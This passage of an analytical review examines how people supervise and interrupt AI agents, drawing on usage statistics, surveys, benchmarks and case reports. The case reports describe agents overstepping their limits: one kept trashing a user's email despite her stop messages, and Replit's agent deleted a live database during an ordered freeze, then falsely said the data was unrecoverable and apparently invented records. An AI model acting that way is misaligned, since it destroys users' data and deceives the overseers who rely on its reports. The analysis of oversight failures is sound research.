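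### An experiment that could tell them apart

None of these studies compares trust after an agent obeys a correction with trust after it ignores one, or after it agrees and then breaks its word. All three happen in practice. A suitable experiment would use a simulated website and an agent whose behaviour the researchers control, with four groups:

| Group | What participants experience |
|---|---|
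| Obeyed | The agent follows the correction and repairs its earlier work |
| Ignored | The agent carries on without responding |
| Acknowledged, then broken | The agent confirms the correction, follows it for a few steps and returns to the old request |
| Watching only | Participants see recordings of sessions from the first group and can't act |

The last group makes it possible to separate the effect of control on trust from the effect of the agent's performance. Its members watch an agent make the same mistakes and receive the same corrections, but they don't make the corrections themselves. If they end up trusting the agent less than the people who did, being in control produced some of those people's trust.

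In each group, half the participants would work with an accurate agent and half with an error-prone one. The researchers would plant errors at known moments and ask participants to press a key whenever something looked wrong, whether or not they intervened. The detection time is the time from when an error becomes visible to the key press. The researchers would also have to count key presses when nothing was wrong, because a person who pressed the key at every step would catch every error.

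To measure reliance, the researchers could offer auto-approve for the next task, with pay that depends on the result. The two readings predict different choices. With invented numbers, the share who accept might look like this:

| | Accurate agent | Error-prone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 50% | 40% |
| In control, if control improves judgement | 65% | 25% |
| In control, if control only comforts | 65% | 55% |

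The average over both agents is 45% in both the first and second rows, so it would hide the difference. The researchers should also ask about trust both before and after participants see the final result. Otherwise they could not tell whether an ignored correction lowered trust only because it led to a worse booking.

He et al. calculated that they needed 244 people to detect a medium-sized effect among four groups. This design has eight groups and looks for a difference between differences, so it would probably need at least twice as many. It would also need several sessions, because a broken promise may matter much more to someone who has let the agent handle their travel bookings for a month than to someone who is still experimenting. None of the Magentic-UI participants had used the system before, and many gave it requests just to find out what it could do.

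## Usage records: how often people interrupt deployed agents, and why

People who use an agent for their own work have real deadlines and months to form habits, unlike study participants who try one for an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of records of this everyday use. Its main finding is that more experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often and also interrupt it more often. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Other researchers doubt that people can supervise agents well for long, and the records are consistent with both views.

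### Turns, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic used two sources. Claude Code sessions show tasks from start to finish. Requests to its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, cover a wider range of agents. But Anthropic can't reliably link those requests into sessions, so it examined them one tool call at a time.

In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling.

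The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that people now give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. But many turns may be short because the requests are small.

Anthropic mainly compared users by experience, measured by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

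Anthropic offers one explanation for both increases. Newer users more often approve each action, so they can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting. Anthropic suggests that with experience, people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in. It argues that supervision depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent, so it would benefit if governments took that advice.

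*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, puts less weight on the increase, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

The API data show a similar drop in step-by-step control. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones and 73% overall. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. Claude made these judgements, and when Anthropic checked them by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the real level of involvement is probably lower.

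Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions per session and interruptions per turn are different measures, so the first can fall while the second rises. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from a later, overlapping period, a typical session has about four turns. If users interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt roughly once every three sessions. Either Anthropic's employees had much longer sessions, or their "interventions" included other things, such as ordinary follow-up messages.

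### Why people interrupt, and why the agent stops

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. These are the most common:

| Why people interrupt | Share | Why Claude Code stops by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
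| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

At least 14% of the interruptions came from people who had enough help or wanted to take over, so those interruptions don't necessarily reflect a mistake by the agent. The largest category combines details the user left out with errors the agent made, and the published figures don't separate the two. The listed reasons add up to only 68%.

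Changed requirements are central to the StreamBench experiments but account for only one in twenty real interruptions. Missing context is a much more common cause, so the additions in InterruptBench are closer to ordinary use.

Developers give similar reasons when researchers ask them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Respondents said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for.

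Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic regards these pauses as a form of oversight because the agent hands a decision back to the person. The company acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often the agent asks.

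### Other explanations for the increase

An experienced user may interrupt more turns simply because each turn contains more work. Suppose a turn of ordinary length has a 5% chance of an interruption, and that the risk stays the same throughout the turn. A turn $x$ times as long then has this chance:

$$P(x) = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^x$$

If experienced users' turns were 84% longer ($x = 1.84$), the chance of an interruption would be 9%. That would account for the whole increase even if no one watched more closely.

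A difference of that size is plausible. In its later study, Anthropic found that a typical request from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. The study defines an expert by knowledge of the task's subject, not by time spent using Claude Code. But if long-term users' turns were longer by the same factor of 2.4, the formula would predict interruptions in almost 12% of them. People could then be interrupting more turns while interrupting less often per action. The study of autonomy reports only the rate per turn.

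The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so a person would need to average about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750.

Such people may have behaved differently from the start. For example, if a sixth of new users interrupt 10% of turns and the rest interrupt 4%, the average is 5%. If people in the larger group then leave until the frequent interrupters make up five-sixths of those who remain, the average rises to 9%, although nobody has changed their habits. This concern is realistic because, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, the freedom that developers gave their agents varied much more from person to person than from one kind of work to another. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show whether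 their habits change.

Anthropic's explanation also requires the additional interruptions to happen while people are using auto-approve, and the published averages don't show whether they do. For example, if experienced users interrupted 4.5% of turns in the 40% of sessions with auto-approve and 12% in the other 60%, the average would still be 9%, assuming equally long sessions. In this hypothetical case, people using auto-approve would interrupt slightly less often than new users do.

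Part of the rise in auto-approve probably comes from people learning the settings. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so a newcomer who has never opened the settings counts as cautious. A company could also raise the auto-approve rate by making a more automatic mode the default, even if people's trust in the agent stayed the same. Anthropic acknowledges the effect of defaults and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

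Claude did much of the classifying. This is a smaller problem for the main finding, because the software can count interruptions and auto-approved sessions directly. It is a bigger problem for the data on why people interrupt, how difficult tasks are and whether tasks succeed. Anthropic's researchers had limited means of checking those labels because, for privacy reasons, they couldn't read the underlying conversations.

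Users in the study weren't asked whether they trusted the agent, and the study doesn't report what happened after an interruption. A person who interrupts three times may be supervising closely or repeating a correction that the agent keeps failing to follow.

### Sessions that outsiders can read

Independent researchers can examine such cases in the public dataset from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains sessions that developers agreed to publish. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite repeated corrections. In another, the user asked for a change to a README file and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and resent the request word for word.

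By September 2026, the dataset contained almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, and about 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, which is close to the rate among Anthropic's newer users, though the mix of people and products differs.

Users waited for the agent to finish and then objected about ten times as often as they interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call these objections *pushback*, which covers messages that correct the agent, reject its work or report that something is broken. They found pushback after 45.7% of turns.

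The pushback figure is uncertain because a small language model assigned the labels. On 100 test messages, it agreed with human experts 79% of the time on which were pushback. If its error rate was the same on the full dataset and every error went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. It was also instructed to favour the pushback label when it was unsure and a message contained words such as "wrong" or "broken". The interruption count doesn't depend on this model, because the coding agent's log marks interruptions.

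The figures for how often agents ask questions conflict with Anthropic's. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, a smaller share than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising. One likely cause is that they counted only uses of a special question tool, but an agent can also end its turn with a question in ordinary text. Anthropic seems to have counted more broadly, since its list of reasons for stopping includes requests for credentials and test results.

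Many interruptions came before the agent had changed anything. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one Claude Code uses to end its planning and present the plan, although this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve the plan at this point, so some of these interruptions may be refusals. If Anthropic also counts refused plans as interruptions, some of the interruptions it attributes to monitoring came from users deciding whether to approve a plan.

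Interruptions, pushback and agents' questions all stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50%. This doesn't fit the idea that people stop paying attention once the agent does most of the work, but there is also no sign that they replaced approvals with more interruptions.

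The developers in SWE-chat chose to install a new tool that publishes their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it. The dataset also tends to lack sessions where the user threw away all of the agent's work, which are probably the ones where corrections worked worst. *AgentLogs* (2026) avoids this selection by collecting 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, from GitHub's cloud agent without asking developers to opt in. But that agent runs on GitHub's servers, so its users may not be watching it work.

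More capable agents seem to need fewer corrections. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned SWE-chat sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, and agents that performed better received fewer corrections. The simulated user couldn't interrupt during a turn, so this result covers only pushback between turns. It is consistent with the fall in interventions among Anthropic's employees. Anyone comparing new users with experienced ones should therefore check whether both groups used the same models.

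### Agents that stop because their developers planned it

Users of coding agents are unusually free to choose when to step in, whereas many business agents run a fixed procedure that includes a human check. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in regular or pilot use, along with 20 detailed case studies. Of the 60 systems with data on human intervention, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five.

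Here, "intervened" mostly refers to stops that developers planned in advance. In one case study, the agent recommends how to deal with a technical incident and engineers carry out the recommendation. Another agent prepares requests for insurance approval in a fixed sequence. It checks the coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Only one agent in the case studies explores without such constraints, and it works in an isolated environment where automatic tests check its output.

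Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025 and reached many respondents through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not describe agents in general today. They asked developers how their systems work but did not observe the users, so their data don't show whether a person who must approve a recommendation every five steps reads it carefully or clicks without looking.

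The rates from these sources look comparable until one sets out what each of them counts:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code users | Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Anthropic, own employees | Human interventions per session | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Turns that the user interrupts | 4.5% |
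| Baumann and colleagues | Objections after the agent has stopped | 45.7% of turns |
| Pan and colleagues | Steps before a person intervenes | At most ten in 68% of systems |

### Do experienced users still supervise?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper reviews earlier research and presents no new data.

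Part of the argument is that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can check them. It also keeps asking for permission, and people tire of the requests and begin to approve them without reading. If the agent is usually right, people also lose track of what it is doing because they rarely need to get involved, so they have to catch up quickly when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

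The other part concerns skill. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over in an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link prolonged use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice abnormalities. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions.

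This evidence supports the conclusion only indirectly. Writing an essay with a chatbot is different from supervising an agent, and a change in brain connectivity doesn't show that someone would miss a wrong file deletion. Some of the evidence on coding agents comes from developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds.

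Both sides consider frequent approval requests a poor safeguard, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. The two sides disagree about whether someone who watches an agent but rarely has to act can stay alert enough to step in. Anthropic bases its case on people who did step in, but its records can't show how many errors those people missed.

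The usage records are evidence against the strongest form of the pessimistic view, that experience makes people passive. Anthropic found that people interrupted more turns as they gained experience. In SWE-chat, users objected to about half of the agent's turns even when it wrote nearly all the code.

But most of those objections came after the agent had stopped, so they are weak evidence that people were watching it work. Developers seem to rely heavily on a third approach, letting the agent finish and then inspecting the result. This works well for code, which they can test and discard, but it would not have helped the traveller whose agent had already paid for the wrong flight.

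Inspecting the result also misses actions that leave no trace in it, such as a command that reads a password file. Wu and colleagues asked the same developers how carefully they reviewed code and approved actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. People who gave their agents more freedom did this more often, and so did people who knew of security or privacy incidents. The link with knowing of incidents suggests that warnings alone don't make people more careful, though heavy users may simply hear about more incidents.

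This is the best evidence against the reassuring version of Anthropic's reading, because it shows the same people supervising both carefully and carelessly. The evidence is limited because the developers described their own habits, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and suspiciously fast answers. A developer may also have good reason to approve some actions quickly, such as listing the files in a folder.

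Errors can get through even when people correct the agent often. In SWE-chat, code changes written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 detectable security weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, versus 0.12 for changes written by people alone, but the rate of pushback was about the same in both kinds of session. Users apparently noticed when a feature didn't work and missed some flaws that had no visible effect. The comparison doesn't prove that the agent caused the whole difference, because people may choose different tasks for it. Also, a single rule about how projects refer to outside code accounts for a third of the weaknesses found.

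Knowledge of the subject helps when a session goes wrong, so the warning about skills matters if it is correct. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts'. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Claude judged a person's expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so the measure partly depends on how the session went. These figures also don't show whether using the agent weakened anyone's skills.

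Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring supervision directly. A company could record how long people take to review an agent's requests and check whether that time falls while they keep approving just as many. It could also plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many of them people catch. Shorter reviews would be hard to interpret, because people also get quicker at recognising harmless commands, but approving a planted error is a clear failure of supervision. Both methods involve monitoring employees, which the paper acknowledges is a risk.

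## Case reports: stop commands that did not work

Usage records contain hundreds of thousands of interruptions, but they don't show what the agents did next. Case reports cover far fewer events in much more detail. In one of the best-known cases, an agent kept deleting a researcher's email while she typed orders to stop. In another, an agent deleted a company's database during a freeze its user had ordered.

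A stop command can fail because the program doesn't deliver it to the model, because the model reads it and continues anyway, or because the stop control doesn't reach whatever is running. Each failure needs a different remedy, and people who have just lost data can't always tell which one occurred.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone through WhatsApp. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that the agent had worked well for weeks on a "toy" inbox of unimportant mail and had gained her trust. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox.

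Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and transcribes her screenshot, which shows when she sent each message:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 6:00 pm | Yue asks the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and adds "don't action until I tell you to" |
| 6:00 | She asks what is going on and what the agent is doing |
| 6:01 | She writes "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 | She writes "Stop don't do anything" |
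| 6:03 | She writes "STOP OPENCLAW" |
| Later | She runs to the Mac mini and ends the agent's processes by hand |

The agent kept running commands throughout. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which Yue told the agent that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan first. That count comes from the agent, and people can usually recover trashed mail for a while, so the permanent loss may have been small. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent reportedly "attempted to delete" her emails.

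Landymore presents lines such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old" as the agent's answers to Yue. In Willison's transcription they are comments inside the commands, the notes that programmers write to label a step. As comments, they show only that the agent was still following its plan, not that it had read her messages and dismissed them.

### Why the deletion started and why it continued

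Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising of a long conversation, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she added the new inbox, so without the instruction, the rest of the conversation would have led it to continue archiving. OpenClaw keeps session transcripts that users can open, and hers would show whether the instruction survived.

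Compaction also explains only why the deletion started. Her orders to stop were new messages, so something else must have kept them from working.

OpenClaw had a stop command at the time, but nothing she typed matched it. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the source code, shows the old rule. Apart from the typed command "/stop", the program recognised only six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". It ignored capital letters, but the word had to be the entire message, without even an exclamation mark. "STOP" would therefore have ended the run, unlike "STOP OPENCLAW". Days later, OpenClaw (2026) added all three of her phrases to the list.

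The program treated any other message as ordinary input. By default, it held messages that arrived during a run and gave them to the model together once the run had ended, according to Clawdbot's *Command Queue* (2026), documentation from January under one of OpenClaw's earlier names. If Yue was using a similar version with that default, the model did not receive her objections while it was deleting her mail.

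On this reading, delivery of the stop command failed, so the episode isn't evidence that the model defied her. But her version and settings aren't public. If she had turned on steering, the model may have received the messages and continued anyway. Some models have failed to comply with stop instructions in tests, so even a delivered command might not have ended the deletions.

Steering could also have come too late, because under OpenClaw's current rules it still waits for a running tool to finish. If "Keep looping" described a loop inside a single command, that command could have processed the whole inbox before the model read any of Yue's messages.

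PC Gamer cites a reply on X pointing out that a plain "stop" would have worked. It finds it odd that Yue didn't try one, and raises the possibility that none of the story is real. The source code confirms that "stop" would have worked. It also shows that the program would not have recognized the phrases in her screenshot as stop commands, which makes her account easier to believe but doesn't prove that the events took place.

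### A stop message and the end of a process

A person using a phone types ordinary messages and stop commands into the same chat window, so the two look the same. They take different routes through the software, and ending the process on the computer takes a third route.

| What the person does | What has to work | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary message | The program delivers it and the model complies | All of the work, until the model changes course |
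| Sends a recognised stop phrase | The program receives the message and matches the phrase | Background processes that the agent started |
| Ends the processes on the computer | The person can reach the computer | Requests that other services have already accepted |

A recognised phrase has a large advantage over an ordinary message because the model has no part in the decision. The program cancels the run, clears the waiting messages and stops any subagents. But it acts only on phrases in its list. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists about twenty in English, each of which must still be sent on its own. "Stop deleting my email" is not among them, so the program would pass it to the model as a normal instruction. Matching is strict because a program that ended the run whenever a message contained the word "stop" would also end it when someone asked for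 a hotel near a bus stop.

According to the same page, users should stop background processes by asking the agent to run a command that kills them, so this last step again depends on the model.

Ending the processes on the host doesn't depend on the model or on OpenClaw's message handling, because the operating system does it. This worked for Yue once she reached the machine. But the program may stop before it can record where it was, and the email service keeps any changes already made. Revoking the agent's access to the mail account doesn't rely on the model either, and it leaves the rest of the computer alone. For both methods, the person needs to know what to do before the agent goes wrong, and needs a device that can do it. Yue could message the agent from her phone but had no way to shut it down from there.

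### The Replit database

In the second case nobody typed "stop" during the deletion, because the user learned of it afterwards. He had given the order in advance.

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, spent several days in July 2025 making an application with Replit's agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he said he had told it not to change any code without permission. He had also declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system.

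The agent had ignored code freezes before. *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, from Geeks Around Globe, reproduces a post of 18 July in which Lemkin wrote that he had been excited to get back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day, he and the agent had rewritten and improved the main pages. The agent then deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

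According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his experiment and asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze. The agent replied that it had. In screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, it wrote that it had "panicked" and called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

The agent also falsely claimed that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin ran Replit's rollback anyway and got the data back, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit's introductory guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes, according to The Stack. Replit's chief executive apologised. Lemkin asked publicly how anyone could use the tool for live systems "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

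Several reports add that the agent invented data to hide the deletion. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, puts the number of fake user records at four thousand. But Tom's Hardware lists made-up data among Lemkin's complaints from before the deletion, so the agent may have invented at least some of the data for other reasons.

The failure here was most likely in the model's response. Lemkin had imposed the freeze before the deletion, so no message was waiting in a queue. When he questioned the agent, it referred to his rule about showing all proposed changes first. This suggests that the agent had the rule in its context before the deletion but does not prove it, since the agent may have found the rule only when he asked.

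The software also failed. Whatever Lemkin meant by a freeze, no technical control enforced it. He had given the order only in the conversation, and the agent could still delete everything in the live database.

Huang's broader lesson from the two cases is that people authorise a whole task while the software checks single operations, so a user can approve many harmless-looking steps that add up to a disaster. This is a real problem, but it fits these cases only loosely, because deleting a live database and trashing a whole inbox are destructive operations in themselves. An enforced approval before each would probably have been enough to prevent the harm. Huang's narrower observation that neither product treated the user's limit as a lasting constraint fits better.

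### Why an apology is weak evidence

Both agents apologised fluently. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction not to act, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It later said, "It won't happen again".

If Yue is right that compaction removed the instruction, "I remember" can't describe what was in the model's context while it was deleting. Her question mentioned the rule, and a language model can say it remembers a rule that the user has just restated. If the instruction had survived, the agent broke a rule it still had, which makes its promise even less reliable. Yue can't tell from the reply which one happened, because it would read the same in both cases.

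The agent's statement that it "panicked" is also weak evidence of what caused the command. The word makes the deletion sound like a familiar human reaction, but the model produced it afterward, in answer to an accusation. Lemkin was able to test the agent's claim about whether the data still existed, and it was wrong. He had less reason to accept its untestable account of its own motives.

Before the deletion, he had made the agent write him an apology email for its earlier behaviour. By his account, the email contained lies or half-truths, and the agent still went on to break the freeze.

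An agent's promise in a conversation changes only the text that the model will read next. It may have some effect while it stays in the context, but it doesn't remove any of the agent's permissions and can disappear in the next compaction, as the original instruction apparently did. Repeating the conditions that caused the failure would give better evidence than a promise. Yue could give the agent a copy of her large inbox with the same instruction and see whether it waits after compaction. Her weeks with the toy inbox could not have tested this if, as she believes, compaction happened only because the real inbox was so large. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and admitted that she had become overconfident.

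Lemkin's behaviour before the deletion is harder to describe as overconfidence. He later said that the agent had constantly ignored his freezes, yet he still let it work near live data. Tom's Hardware reports that he had started calling it "Replie" out of frustration but still seemed positive about it overall at the end of day eight. His stated trust had already fallen in one respect, but he relied on the agent almost as much as before, perhaps because it was so useful for everything else.

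### The failures that people hear about

The two cases show that an agent can keep deleting mail for minutes after its user objects, and that an order to change nothing may not protect a database. They don't show how often either happens. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue's post had close to ten million views, and her job was part of the reason. People whose agents stop when told to have little reason to post about it, so successful corrections are seldom reported.

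Most articles about these two cases repeat the same few posts and screenshots, so the number of articles adds little evidence. The useful independent evidence is OpenClaw's source code for Yue's case, which bears on why her messages failed, and the apology from Replit's chief executive for Lemkin's.

Researchers can turn such reports into tests that measure how often agents overstep their limits. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes one such test, AuthorizationBench. Its designers collected 44 cases from sources such as social media and news reports and expanded them into 286 tasks, each of which gives the agent a real opportunity to exceed what the user has allowed. Agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four recent models, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the program around it. Models that completed more tasks were no better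 at staying within their limits.

Agents overstepped more often when no obvious harm followed (20.8%) than when it did (17.9%). Few people would post about an overstep that did them no harm, so news reports probably miss most of them. But the designers chose situations known to lead agents to overstep, so 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. It also measures whether agents respect a limit the user has already set, as in Lemkin's freeze, rather than whether they obey someone who is typing "stop".

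## How repeated corrections change what an agent may do later

Jason Lemkin had ordered more than one code freeze before Replit's agent deleted his database, but none of them changed which commands the agent could run. To affect later work, a correction has to persist in some form. It can stay in the agent's memory, change its permissions, be used to train a later model, or lead the company to change the product. These routes differ in how long the correction lasts and how it affects the agent's *scope of action*, the set of actions the agent may take without asking.

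| Route | How long a correction lasts | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Until a summary drops it | Narrows or widens it, but only through the model's choices |
| A saved note or rule file | Until someone changes the file | The same, but in later sessions too |
| A permission rule | For the session, or until someone removes the rule | "Don't ask again" widens it; a deny rule narrows it |
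| Training | As long as people use that version of the model | Depends on what the training rewards |
| A company decision | Until the company changes the product again | Either way, and for many users at once |

### Limits that disappear during a session

A correction typed into the conversation lasts until compaction leaves it out of the summary. Summer Yue believed this had happened to her instruction to wait before deleting email. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around a case like hers.

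Their agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b and could list, read and delete emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until instructed. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program summarised it. A scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent never deleted anything before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

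The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions and omitted it in 75. Agents made unapproved deletions in 2 of the 25 sessions and 28 of the 75. Losing the instruction made such deletions much more likely, though most agents that lost it deleted nothing. When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. These results make Yue's explanation look more credible, although her agent may have used a different model.

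Estimates of how often summaries lose an instruction vary widely. Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions into long conversations, and on average 17% survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and found that 81% of instructions survived the next summary. With a second language model as judge, the figure was about 75%.

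The two tests differ in ways that probably explain most of the gap. Wang and colleagues usually placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated material, and many of their summarising models were small. In the real sessions, the instructions concerned the work in progress. The higher figure is the better guide to coding agents, but it hides a large difference between kinds of instruction:

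| Kind of instruction | Share lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that the summarising model keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also reread its files to find out what it was building, but an order to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation. Some of the seven categories contain few of the 269 instructions, and the researchers didn't measure whether agents went on to break the rules they had lost. Still, corrections that narrow an agent's scope are among those most likely to disappear, so the scope can return to what it was without anyone deciding to widen it.

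The losses also accumulate. In a second test by Salle and colleagues, agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth summary about two were gone. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule can't be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although both had instructions to preserve constraints. Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first summary, so the lost rules can't have caused it.

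Where a rule is stored strongly affects whether models still follow it after compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to do something the rules prohibited. No model broke a rule that was still in the context, but after compaction, models did so in 30% of runs. In a smaller comparison, compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which the program sends unchanged. When the same rule was an ordinary user instruction, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points.

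Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so 30% isn't an estimate for any product. The experiment is more useful for showing that whether an agent obeyed depended more on the summary than on the agent reading it. One agent, based on the model GLM, broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model.

This suggests a simple remedy of storing limits outside the summary and adding them back afterwards. A tool that Wang and colleagues built to do this preserved more than 90% of the instructions in all three of their controlled settings. Claude Code does something similar for saved rules, reloading the project's main rule file and the agent's own notes from disk after compaction, according to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), a personal blog post.

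### Corrections saved for later sessions

Every new Claude Code session starts with an empty context. Anthropic describes two ways to carry knowledge over: CLAUDE.md, a file of rules that people write, and "auto memory", notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. The program loads both at the start of each conversation, but only as text for the model to consider. Anthropic recommends using a *hook*, a script that runs before each tool call, to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

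A saved note can prevent a repeated mistake when the agent has no other way to know which choice is right. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved. In five runs per condition on each of two models, agents without the recorded decision always chose the wrong module, and agents with it never did. The agents called the choice a tie, but five random choices would all be wrong only about 3% of the time, so the models probably had a built-in preference that the note overrode.

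Agents may not save or look up such notes without help. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents with memory tools saved at most one note in each of five runs, even though their instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. In another run, the memory already held four relevant notes, but the agent never consulted it in 114 turns. It seems safer for the program running the agent to add the notes to the context automatically, as Claude Code does.

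Even then, the agent may not follow them. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a coding agent went against a developer's earlier correction. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files, and tested six models on them. The tasks themselves never mentioned the preferences being checked.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
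|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

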